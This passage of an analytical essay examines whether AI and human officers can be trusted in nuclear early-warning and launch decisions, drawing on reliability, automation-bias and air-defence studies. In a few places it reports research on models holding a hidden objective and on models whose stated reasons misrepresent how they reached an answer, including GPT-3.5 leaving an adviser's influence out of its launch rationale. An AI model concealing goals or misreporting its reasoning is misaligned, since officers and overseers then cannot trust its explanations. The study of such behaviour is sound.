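Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson tested whether errors are independent. Programmers working separately wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification, and Knight and Leveson ran each version on a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, but they failed together far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so even programmers working separately tend to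 make mistakes in the same places. They still found that several versions together were more reliable than one.

That gain is almost impossible to measure at the levels that matter. Butler and Finelli imagine programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, two programs would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually failed together once in ten million hours, a test lasting a hundred years would most likely produce no joint failure, and engineers assuming independence might then report a figure a thousand times better than the true one. Confirming directly that two warning networks are wrong together less than once in a million harmless events would again take three million trials.

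### Looking inside the network

If engineers could see how a network reaches its answers, they would need fewer trials to trust it. Research on this has advanced quickly. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced the steps by which one of Anthropic's models produced particular answers. When the model added 36 and 59, one internal path estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, as taught in school. Its explanation was therefore poor evidence of its method, which matters if officers would rely on a model's stated reasons for calling something an attack.

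The researchers' method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Inspection can still find specific flaws. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth, which could talk to the model but had no access to its internals or training data, failed.

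In a warning network, inspection might reveal that the score depends on the unnaturally clean edge around a simulated missile. Engineers could then correct the training data before the network was used on real events. Trials on similar simulations would not have prompted that correction. But those teams knew there was something to find. An inspector who finds no flaw in a warning network can't say how likely it is that one remains, so inspection does not yet provide an error rate for the launch calculation.

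### Proposals for nuclear forces

Nuclear commands already measure reliability, but mostly how reliably launch orders are carried out. In a June 2020 instruction that Hayes obtained, Strategic Command asks the armed services to estimate the probability that crews will receive a valid launch order and execute it in time. For one airborne link to the missile fields, connectivity of 99% is rated green and anything under 96% is rated red. These figures do not measure whether the warning behind the order was true. Hayes found no measures for AI components in the instruction, such as their rate of false alarms, though he says the command may have revised it since.

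Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, propose a numerical limit on the risk of an accidental launch, such as one in ten million a year. They take the idea from civil nuclear power, where American regulators set a goal in 1986 of less than one large radioactive release per million years of reactor operation. Analysts would list the events that could start an accident, estimate how often each safeguard fails, and multiply to estimate the overall risk.

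Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI component produces one false threat report a year. Other systems fail to correct one in 100 such reports, officers miss one in 100 of those that remain, and a leader acts on one in ten of the reports that get through. The risk of acting on a false report is then one in 100,000 a year, a hundred times the proposed limit. If officers trust reports more when the other systems confirm them, and so miss half of the errors that reach them, the risk is 5,000 times the limit. As with the two sensors, the answer depends mainly on whether the safeguards fail independently.

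Experience could never confirm such a figure, since that would take 30 million years without an accidental launch. Existing arrangements would also fall far short if the average estimate of Barrett and colleagues is anywhere near right, because their 2% a year is 200,000 times the limit. Saltini and Pan concede that governments may find it infeasible to quantify the risk, but argue that trying would still show how little a bare promise of human control guarantees. This defence is reasonable, because the attempt would at least force designers to state which safeguards they assume to be independent. However, there would also need to be a limit on missed attacks, since a system that never reported anything would meet this one.

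The Federation of American Scientists' memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* proposes that the Pentagon and the agency that maintains US warheads write a common procedure for assessing AI in nuclear systems. Evaluators would measure how often a model outputs made-up facts, using data like those it would process in service, which may be secret. They would also test the model with its operators when the operators are tired, distracted or under pressure, and stage attacks on both the model and the operators. The memo sets no pass mark. Such tests could screen out many bad systems, but they could not establish an error rate as low as one in a million.

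The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports on a meeting of more than 60 specialists. Several of them described AI models as "spiky", meaning very good at some tasks and unexpectedly poor at others, which makes a general certificate of little use. One option the report lists is a rule that no tool may move from a supporting role towards decision-making without new tests and fresh authorisation. This would prevent commanders from relying on a detector to recognise attacks just because it had a good record of detecting single launches.

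The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) urges every nuclear-armed state to hold fail-safe reviews. NTI's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* defines these as periodic examinations of a country's whole nuclear weapon system, meant to find weaknesses that could lead to accidental or unauthorised use. A government can hold one without negotiating with anyone. A new American review, which Congress required in 2022, ended in 2024 with a briefing to Congress.

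An earlier American review had at least one concrete result. According to NTI's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026), the committee considered coded locks for nuclear weapons at sea, and the Pentagon had fitted them to its missile submarines by 1996 or 1997. Much of the report is still classified, so outsiders can't tell what became of most of its recommendations.

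In September 2026, NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* called for reviews that take account of AI. It warned that earlier reviews assumed engineers could adequately test the technology, and that this may no longer be true. Reviewers can't remove that difficulty, but they can recommend safeguards that work whether or not anyone has measured the error rate. For example, a coded lock stops a crew from firing without authority, whatever their reason, but it would not prevent a launch if a president believed a false alarm and released the codes.

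The 1992 committee also studied devices that would destroy a missile after launch, which could reduce the harm from a mistaken launch. Little is publicly known about what it recommended. An enemy who obtained the destruct signal could use it to destroy missiles launched in a real retaliation. The devices might also make leaders more willing to launch. If they cut the expected harm of a mistaken launch from ten times that of a missed attack to the same level, the probability of a real attack needed to justify launching would fall from 91% to 50%.

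## Do people judge better?

Psychologists have compared expert judgement with simple formulas since the 1950s, and the formulas usually do as well or better. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 such comparisons. Experts predicted outcomes such as students' grades or whether parolees would commit new crimes, and a formula predicted the same outcomes by adding up a few recorded facts. The formula was about as accurate as the experts, or more accurate, in all but one comparison.

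Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) combined 136 comparisons of experts' predictions with those made by formulas, mostly from medicine and psychology. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and the experts did clearly better in only eight comparisons. The experts did worse relative to the formulas when they had extra information from interviewing the person whose future they were predicting.

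Formulas benefit from being consistent. Goldberg (1970) asked 29 psychologists to judge from personality-test scores whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. He then fitted a formula to each psychologist's judgements, without using the true diagnoses. The formula was usually more accurate than the psychologist it imitated, because it applied the same rule to every patient, while the psychologist weighed the scores inconsistently.

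Engineers could build such a formula for missile warning by fitting it to officers' judgements of simulated warnings, so they wouldn't need records of real attacks. The formula would remove the effects of tiredness and mood. But it would also repeat any mistake that the officers share, and nobody could check its answers against a real attack, whereas Goldberg could check his against diagnoses.

This research casts doubt on whether an officer reading a screen will judge better than a program reading the same data. If the launch decision has to come from data alone, there is little reason to prefer the officer. The case for people depends on what they know or can find out beyond the data.

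### The broken leg

Meehl described one kind of case in which a person should overrule a formula. Suppose a formula correctly gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday. Anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. Broken legs are too rare to be included in it, but their effect is obvious.

In two of the five false alarms between 1978 and 1995, one fact from outside the sensors would have been enough to show that the alarm was false. In January 1978 that fact was the training run, and in 1995 it was Norway's launch notice. The American alarms of 1979 and 1980 were different, because a program connected directly to the sensors could have rejected them. In the remaining case, Petrov had several weak reasons for doubt but no decisive fact.

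People also tend to see exceptions to a formula where there are none. *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1989) concluded that experts who may overrule a formula do so too often, and that their changes make predictions less accurate overall. But the studies behind that conclusion counted every error equally, and the possible errors in a launch decision are not equally serious.

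An officer who may cancel a program's launches can be worth having even if the officer is less accurate than the program. In an invented example, 100 alarms each mean a 91% chance of attack, so 91 are real and 9 are false. A program that launches on all of them makes 9 errors. The officer correctly cancels 6 of the 9 false alarms but also cancels 9 of the 91 real ones, which raises the total to 12 errors. If a mistaken launch is ten times as bad as a missed attack, the officer still reduces the total loss from 90 to 39, because 3 mistaken launches count for 30 and 9 missed attacks count for 9.

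The officer in this example can at least tell false alarms from real ones better than chance. Whether actual officers can do this depends on how good their intuition is.

### When intuition deserves trust

The psychologists Gary Klein and Daniel Kahneman held opposite views of experts. Klein had studied fire commanders who sensed danger before they could explain it, while Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of judgement. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that intuition is trustworthy only if the environment is regular enough for the available cues to predict what happens next and the person has had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Fire commanders meet both conditions, because fires obey physics and a commander who misjudges whether a floor will hold finds out within minutes. People who pick shares or forecast distant political events meet neither.

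Kahneman and Klein also warned that confidence is a poor guide to whether the conditions hold. People feel sure of a judgement when the evidence fits a neat story, even if the evidence is weak. *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* lists this problem, the illusion of validity, among four biases that can distort nuclear decisions.

Warning crews get practice and feedback on harmless events. If five rotating crews equally share 130 serious indications a year, an officer who serves on one crew for three years will handle about 78, and will usually learn soon afterwards what each one was. That is enough to become good at recognising familiar faults and test launches, but none of the 78 is likely to be an attack.

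Recognising a large attack meets neither condition, because no such attack has ever happened and an enemy would avoid any expected pattern. A president has far less experience than the crews, even with false alarms. Slovic and Lin were describing a person in this position when they wrote in 2020 that fast, intuitive reactions may be the worst way to make nuclear decisions.

A learned system lacks the same two things. Kahneman and Klein noted that formulas often beat people where cues are only weakly informative, because a formula uses a weak cue the same way every time. But finding out which cues are informative requires knowing past outcomes. A program can practise on millions of simulated attacks and an officer on perhaps a few dozen, but both would learn what the exercise's designers think an attack looks like.

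### Playing the president

Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, and Moritz Kütt, a researcher at the University of Hamburg's peace research institute, built a virtual-reality simulation to see what people do when they are warned of a nuclear attack. They called it The Nuclear Biscuit, after the nickname of the president's code card. Participants take the oath as president and learn that nuclear missiles are on their way. They have about seven minutes to decide whether to fire America's land-based missiles before the attack destroys those missiles.

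Advisers offer the participant three ways to retaliate. The simulation ends when a military aide displays the codes for the order, so the participant never learns whether the attack was real. An interview follows. Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security says Weiner and Kütt collected data from Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington from September to December 2021. It describes the work as one experiment and two "controlled observations".

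Most participants launched, but accounts differ on how many. The Financial Times reported that 90% of 79 participants chose a counter-strike. In *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, her notes on an interview with Weiner, Riles writes that two-thirds launched "even when warned of uncertainty or potential false alarms". The 90% figure better fits Kütt's own description, in ISPR's *'15 minutes to save the world'*, that "only very few decided not to respond".

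Chance alone can't explain the gap between 90% and 67%. With 79 people, an observed share of 90% is compatible with a true rate as low as about 81%. The two figures may count different groups, since officials, congressional staff and journalists also tried the simulation in demonstrations. Weiner and Kütt (2025, *Nuclear Biscuit*) deposited the transcripts of play and the interviews in a public data archive, so other researchers can count for themselves.

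Even the lower figure, two-thirds, is worrying because it is twice the chance of launching that Barrett and colleagues assumed for a leader who, in calm times, believes a false alarm may be real. Weiner said participants "wished they knew more" but felt pressure to decide anyway. By the earlier formula, someone who thinks a mistaken launch is ten times worse than a missed attack should launch only if they are at least 91% sure the attack is real. People who feel they are missing something important are unlikely to be that sure.

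The participants weren't presidents, though, and they knew that nobody would die. Some may have launched to see what happened next, or because they thought launching was the point of the exercise. The simulation also starts with the president's decision, whereas officers stopped the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 before any president had to choose. The lack of launches in those years is therefore weak evidence of what a president would have done.

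Weiner and Kütt concluded that a president facing an incoming strike is unlikely to decide in the rational way that American policy assumes. The share of people who chose to launch doesn't prove this by itself, because someone who values the land-based missiles highly enough could rationally launch. It would be better evidence if people changed their choices when nothing relevant had changed.

### What is on the list of options

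In a survey experiment, Weiner gave some people only a list of nuclear strikes with different death tolls, and gave others the same list with an explicit option not to launch. Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* reports that more people declined to launch when the list included that option. Those who switched would otherwise have picked the strike with the fewest deaths. Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente, in *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, describe the effect as large, with many people choosing not to launch when they can see the option and most retaliating when they can't.

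A president can always decline to launch, even if that option is not on the list. Weiner infers that people who would have preferred to hold back did not have the presence of mind to say so. A more mundane explanation is that they were answering a survey, where people normally pick from the answers provided. Printing "do not launch" on the same page as the strikes, in the same format, would be easy and could help even if Weiner's explanation is only partly right.

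The largest study of this kind concerns a different decision, whether to use nuclear weapons first in a war that the United States is winning. In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), Slovic, Peterson and colleagues told 2,957 American adults about an imaginary ground war with Iran. They could continue the war and lose a stated number of American troops, or end it with a nuclear strike on an Iranian city. One group read that the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, and another read 2 million.

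Support for the strike was 31.6% in the first group and 27.6% in the second, though the second strike would kill twenty times as many people. The researchers attribute the small difference to psychic numbing, the tendency of feelings to stop growing as the number of victims grows. The numbing was incomplete, since 50% supported the smaller strike and 36% the larger one when the war would kill 40,000 American troops.

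Everyone then chose again with both strikes on the list. In the group that had first seen only the larger strike, total support for using a nuclear weapon rose from 27.6% to 40.0%. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Slovic and Lin (2026) cite this rise as evidence that comparing options makes a terrible one look acceptable (*AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*).

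The rise by itself is weak evidence of faulty reasoning. A person who prefers the smaller strike to the ground war, and the ground war to the larger strike, would make the same switch and still be consistent. In the other group, which gained only the option of a worse strike, support rose only from 31.6% to 32.2%.

In the second round, both groups had the same three options, but 40.0% of one group supported some nuclear strike, compared with 32.2% of the other. The researchers had assigned people to the groups at random, so the strike they saw first accounts for the difference of nearly eight points. A president's choice could likewise depend on which option an adviser mentions first.

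In tests by Jensen and colleagues, the options offered also affected language models' answers, so using a machine would not remove the influence of whoever writes the list of options. Engineers could at least test a model, unlike a president, by rerunning it with the options in many orders.

Slovic and Lin argue more broadly that better information won't cure numbing, since the participants in the Iran study had exact casualty figures. They also expect AI to worsen leaders' judgement in a crisis by delivering warnings, images and interpretations faster than anyone can digest them. In one of their hypothetical cases, an AI system correctly detects mobile missile launchers on the move, and a worried official reads more into the movement than the data support. Real crews have made the same kind of mistake.

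### Two airliners

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas, an Iranian airport used by civilian and military planes. About seven minutes later the cruiser shot down the airliner, killing all 290 people aboard.

The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded the flight climbing steadily and sending a civilian identification signal, but crew members reported an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards the ship. The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, traced the belief to an early report of a military identification signal, which probably came from another aircraft still at the airport. The investigators thought that, after that report, at least one officer unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack he expected. A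 sailor checked a timetable but missed the flight, which had left 27 minutes late.

A simple program comparing the reported altitude with the recorded altitude would have exposed the error, and a calmer crew might have caught it too. The captain of USS Sides, an American frigate nearby, tracked the same aircraft and judged that it was not a threat.

The second case is less favourable to machines. On 8 January 2020 an Iranian air-defence unit near Tehran shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752 minutes after take-off, killing 176 people. A few hours earlier, Iran had fired missiles at bases housing American troops in Iraq, and it expected a response. According to Iran's civil aviation authority, the crew had moved their missile launcher and failed to realign its radar with north, so the airliner's direction was shown wrong by more than 100 degrees. The operator mistook the aircraft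 for an incoming threat, could not reach his command centre, and fired without the required approval. A Canadian government team found no evidence that the attack was planned, but concluded that Iran's account left much unexplained.

A program using the misaligned radar would have put the airliner in the same wrong place. Live departure data from the airport would have helped either a program or a person, but a printed timetable would have been of little use because this flight had also left late, by almost an hour.

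Air-defence crews have identified a vast number of aircraft correctly, so these two notorious failures can't be used to estimate an error rate. They do show that trained people can still make disastrous errors. Both crews had minutes or less to decide, and they interpreted what they saw as the attack they expected. A nuclear warning during a crisis would put officers and leaders under the same pressures.

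### Where machines now beat experts

Machines have improved far beyond Meehl's formulas. In *Building Medical Superintelligence*, Microsoft AI (2026) compared its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians on simulated cases in which both could ask questions and order tests. The system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

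Weather forecasting offers an even cleaner comparison, because forecasts can be checked against what the storm did. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025. AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that three-day forecasts by Google DeepMind's model are, on average, as good as earlier models' two-day ones. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that in the 2026 season up to 6 September, the model predicted storms' paths better than the center's official forecasts did, by up to 30% at five days.

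Hurricane forecasters learn within days whether a forecast was right. An average Atlantic season has about 14 named storms, and the National Hurricane Center issues a new forecast for each one every six hours. If each storm lasts a week, forecasters can check nearly 400 forecasts a year, and they also have decades of weather records for training. Storms obey the same physics every year, and forecasters don't face an opponent trying to mislead them.

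Medicine has fewer regularities, but doctors have published huge numbers of cases with a confirmed diagnosis. Every case given to the Microsoft system also had a known answer, and when the system was unsure, it could order another test to help find it. Someone assessing a missile warning may have no further test that would settle the question before the deadline.

These successes are good evidence for using learned systems in the parts of nuclear warning that resemble medicine or meteorology, such as identifying a single rising missile or calculating where it will land. They are weak evidence that such systems could decide whether another government has begun a nuclear war. They also rule out one common argument for keeping people in charge, that machines can't make difficult judgements under uncertainty, since diagnosing the hardest cases in a medical journal requires exactly that.

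### What people can still do

If neither a person nor a program has learned to recognise a nuclear attack, the reasons to prefer a person have little to do with accuracy.

Officers can refuse an order or reject a warning for a reason nobody foresaw, as most of the Soviet command centres did in the 1970s when a fault sent them an order to go on combat alert. Engineers can program a system to abstain, but only under conditions they have written down or trained it to detect. An officer who is free to refuse can also refuse a valid order in a real attack, so the value of that freedom depends on false alarms being much more common than real ones, which they have been so far.

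People can also look for information outside the data, by calling the radar site or the other government. Machines are getting better at this, as the Microsoft system showed by choosing its own questions and tests. A language model with a telephone line could in principle ask a radar crew what they saw. But someone would have to give it that line first, while an officer can walk down the hall to find a source nobody had planned for.

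Fear of the outcome is a less reliable safeguard than it seems. *The Risk of Relying on Cooler Heads to Prevail in Nuclear War* cites research linking fear with caution and anger with taking risks. Its authors, Post, Slovic and McDermott, asked a military sample to imagine a significant escalation against the United States; 89% expected to feel high levels of anger and 29% high levels of fear. People are poor at predicting their own emotions, and an uncertain alarm may frighten them more than a confirmed attack. But if the answers are even roughly right, a leader's feelings could make a launch more likely. A program lacks both this anger and the fear that might make a person hesitate.

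People can be held accountable for their decisions, though they often aren't. The United States paid compensation for Flight 655 without accepting legal liability, and the captain of the Vincennes later received a medal for his time in command. An Iranian court sent the commander of the unit that shot down PS752 to prison. After a mistaken nuclear launch, there might be no court left to punish anyone, so accountability could only help beforehand, by making officers more careful. But an officer who fears blame for missing an attack also has a reason to pass on a warning he doubts.

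## Does a human check make up for the machine's errors?

A reviewer who accepts most alarms can't remove many errors. In the earlier example of a single sensor in calm times, only one alarm in 131 signals a real attack. Suppose an officer reviews all 131 and accepts 118. Even if all 13 rejections are correct, 117 false alarms get through, and the chance that an accepted alarm is real rises only from 0.76% to 0.85%. To reach the earlier launch threshold of 91%, the officer would have to reject all but about one in 1,300 false alarms while accepting every real one.

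In November 2024 China publicly agreed with the United States that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) call this a valuable first step. But a human check adds safety only if the reviewer has information that the machine lacks, enough time to use it, and the willingness to overrule the machine. For example, if a reviewer has the necessary information for 80% of false alarms, enough time in 70% of those cases, and the willingness to overrule in half of those, the check stops only 28% of false alarms.

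A president has the least information of their own, because NORAD has already combined the satellite, radar and intelligence reports by the time a warning reaches them. *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control* (Sankaran, 2019) quotes the physicist Richard Garwin, who wrote that this leaves a leader "simply to endorse the claim of the sensors and the communication systems".

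The person checking the machine may also be unwilling to overrule it. People tend to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence they can see for themselves, which is known as automation bias. The Stanley Center, an American policy organisation, suggests that an officer in Petrov's position today might be considerably less willing to question the machine than he was.

### An experiment modelled on Petrov's alarm

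*AI nuclear integration*, an undergraduate thesis, tested 113 people on a version of Petrov's problem. Each was given five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea, with 25 early-warning indicators per crisis. A reassuring indicator might be a report of no abnormalities, and a worrying one might be a report that enemy communications had suddenly gone almost silent. Participants had a minute and 45 seconds per crisis to estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first.

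One group saw only the indicators. The other two also saw a risk assessment that they believed came from a language model trained on military data, though the researcher controlled its content. After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. The assessments were right all four times for one of the two groups that saw them, but for the other, one wrongly rated a low-risk situation as very dangerous.

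In the fifth crisis, the indicators suggested little danger, but the adviser gave a 67% chance of attack and recommended a strike. Among people whose adviser had always been right, 31.4% launched, compared with 8.8% of those with no adviser and 9.1% of those who had seen the adviser fail. The adviser used the same 25 indicators the participants could read, so its advice contained no new facts.

Participants had some reason to trust the adviser. By the formula that Littlewood and Strigini apply to developers' track records, four successes out of four give a five-in-six chance of another. Someone with under two minutes to read 25 indicators might also suspect that the adviser had spotted a pattern they had missed. But a 67% chance of attack is a weak reason to start a nuclear war. Participants tended to launch once they put the chance above about 61%, which by the earlier formula means they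 treated a mistaken launch as only 1.6 times as bad as a missed attack.

The percentages fit groups of 35, 34 and 44 people, so the main result probably rests on 11 launches in the group of 35, compared with 3 and 4 in the others. The true launch rate for that group could be anywhere from about 19% to 48%. Most participants (68%) reported no relevant expertise, and only one crisis tested their deference. No group received the same advice from a human analyst, so people may defer to any adviser with a good record, human or machine.

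The researcher also ran the test ten times per condition on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, language models that are long outdated. Without an adviser, neither model launched in the fifth crisis. With the adviser that had always been right, GPT-3.5 launched in nine of the ten runs and GPT-4 in four.

In five of those nine launches, GPT-3.5's stated reasons left out the adviser's warning and described the indicators as alarming. An officer reading such an explanation would think that the indicators independently supported the warning, even though the model never launched on the indicators alone. Newer models may give better explanations, but nobody has repeated this test on them.

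### What larger studies found

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants gave an answer, saw a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. After AI advice, the estimated chance of changing it was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the 25% peak to beginners' overconfidence. But the differences are modest, and changing an answer was not always a mistake, because the advice was sometimes right.

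A later study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, who may go on to command such systems. It compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of rounds, compared with 9.0% for the public. These shares appear to include rounds in which the AI was right. In rounds where it was wrong, the rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores.

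The researchers also report that both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the time, but this figure is probably too high. The number of rounds used to calculate it roughly matches the number of all the easier rounds with AI advice, so it probably includes rounds in which the advice agreed with the person's first answer and there was nothing to change.

The cadets may have done better because of their training, but they also took the survey in 2025, after chatbots had become common, whereas the public took it in 2022. An 8% rate of following wrong advice would also be far too high for a reviewer who must stop all but one in 1,300 false alarms.

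Across many kinds of work, a person and a machine together tend to do worse than the better of the two alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined more than 100 experimental studies and found that the pairs scored, on average, 0.23 standard deviations below the better of the two. The pairs did better when the human alone outperformed the AI than when the reverse was true.

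The same researchers repeated the analysis for generative AI, which includes language models, in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). Across 420 papers, people working with AI scored 0.53 standard deviations higher than people working alone. Where experimenters had also tested the AI alone, people working with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations below the better of the person alone and the AI alone. AI agents found and read the papers, and the researchers checked only small samples by hand. Still, the finding matches the earlier one, even though the two analyses share almost no studies.

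These averages show that adding a person to a good machine doesn't necessarily improve it, but they don't show that a warning system would be safer without its officers. The experiments measured speed, accuracy and creative quality, while a launch procedure must above all prevent one very harmful kind of error. A reviewer can make more errors than the machine and still reduce the total harm, as in the earlier example of an officer cancelling launches.

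The effort needed to disagree also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's suggested labels for data and corrected fewer of its errors when a correction took extra work. Staff in a warning centre might need several phone calls to reject an alarm but only one word to accept it. The effect of time pressure is less certain. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, notes that earlier results conflict and may depend on the task.

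### The Patriot shoot-downs

The US Army's Patriot air-defence system can wait for an operator to approve each shot, or fire automatically unless an operator stops it. On 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both men aboard. The computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and showed it heading straight for the crew.

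The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). The crew's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could not see the wider air picture, which would probably have identified the Tornado as friendly. The aircraft's identification transponder had apparently failed, and the Patriot crew had no codes for another identification mode that all coalition aircraft used. Instructors had taught Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, but had given them little practice in recognising false alarms.

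The crew therefore had too little information, too little time and little reason to doubt the computer. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. The American Forces Press Service (2004) reported that American investigators found no negligence, because the crew had followed its procedures and rules of engagement. British investigators put much of the blame on the procedures themselves, which is compatible with the American finding.

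Commanders then added another human step, and it failed within two weeks, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), an account by an Army psychologist who had studied the system since the 1970s. The commanders left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. When radar interference created a false ballistic missile track, an officer ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare, and the system fired automatically. The interceptor found no ballistic missile, but it locked on to an American F-18 fighter and destroyed it.

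The shot followed a human action, but nobody had decided to fire. A nuclear procedure would have the same weakness if an officer could trigger a launch by taking a step they thought only prepared for one.

Training crews to put human judgement first changes the errors they are likely to make but does not eliminate error. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares the Patriot with the Navy's similar Aegis system, whose training emphasised the crew's responsibility and warned that equipment could fail. The crew of the Vincennes, an Aegis ship, disregarded correct data.

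### Why a more reliable machine is harder to supervise

As a machine becomes more reliable, its supervisor has fewer chances to practise catching its errors and more reason to expect that it is right. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited in Kahn and colleagues' study of the cadets, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied.

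After the 2003 shoot-downs, an American general asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley doubts that anyone can reliably meet this demand. People watch poorly when nothing happens for long periods, and when something does happen, they need time to work out what the machine has been doing.

People also lose skills they rarely use. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita note that automation has made flying much safer but has left pilots with less practice for the moments when they must take over. A warning officer who now handles about 78 serious indications in three years would handle fewer than one, on average, if a machine resolved 99% of them.

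Making the machine ask for help more often does not solve the problem if its messages are uninformative. The Military Times opinion article *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) describes a radiation-therapy machine that often stopped with unexplained error messages. Operators got used to pressing a key to continue, sometimes dozens or hundreds of times a day. When a real malfunction occurred, one operator restarted the machine several times and unknowingly gave a patient repeated overdoses.

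A more accurate machine still reduces the total risk if the drop in false alarms outweighs people's greater readiness to act on each one. In the thesis experiment, people were about 3.5 times as likely to launch when the adviser had never failed as when it had failed once. In the earlier hypothetical comparison, a better warning system raised a tenth as many false alarms. If leaders became 3.5 times as likely to act on each one, the chance of a mistaken launch would fall from 1% to 0.35% a decade. It would rise only if they became more than ten times as likely to act. But participants had seen only four correct assessments, and nobody knows how much more people would trust a system after years of them.

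### Would explanations help?

Designers could have the machine explain each alarm so that an officer can judge the reasoning. In the newer analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, people gained more from AI that gave explanations, although the experiments differed in too many other ways to show that the explanations were the cause. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research in which explanations sometimes made people rely on AI too much, but reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's answer was easy compared with solving the problem alone.

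If the system's explanation is that two satellites have detected exhaust over a named missile field, an officer can check it by calling up both images. An explanation that the launches resemble a first strike gives the officer nothing to check, though it may sound more convincing than a score alone.

### Three ways to strengthen the check

The thesis experiment suggests that a simple remedy is to let operators see the machine fail during training. Seeing one failure reduced the launch rate from 31.4% to 9.1%, about the same as with no adviser. But the experiment included no case in which the adviser correctly warned of an attack that the indicators seemed to rule out. People may have learned to judge the advice more carefully, or just to ignore it, in which case they would also dismiss a correct warning. Operators may also learn only the failures they have practised. The Army added incidents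 like those of 2003 to its Patriot training, but Hawley reports that similar errors still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script.

Another approach is to withhold the machine's verdict until the officer has recorded a judgement. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that this reduces over-reliance, but the cadets still relied too much on the AI's advice even though they answered before seeing it. In a warning centre, an officer called to look at a signal would know that something had flagged it. Supervisors could hide this by mixing in simulated attacks, but a simulation on live displays caused the false alarm of November 1979. The procedure also takes time. In Wallace and colleagues' model, cutting an investigation from 11 minutes to 9 raises the share of alarms still unexplained at the deadline from about 4% to 8%.

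Commanders could also require agreement between separate sources. Higgins (2025), in *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, recommends checking AI conclusions against independent information, using several algorithms trained on different data, and keeping a warning system that works without AI. *AI nuclear integration* adds that AI advisers should not receive each other's output, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 deferred to an adviser much as people did.

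The officer should count as a separate source only if they judge without seeing the machine's verdict. Suppose officers accept every real attack as real but otherwise behave like the participants in the thesis. Without the machine's verdict, they would accept about 9% of false alarms, so their approval would multiply the odds of an attack by about 11. After seeing the verdict of a machine they trusted, they would accept 31%, so their approval would multiply the odds by only about 3. A president who knew only that the machine and the officer agreed could not tell which multiplier applied.

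Requiring sources to agree makes the system miss more attacks. If three independent sources each detect 95% of attacks, all three will detect only 86% of them. A common cause could also still produce errors in several sources at once.

### An adviser that may argue only for restraint

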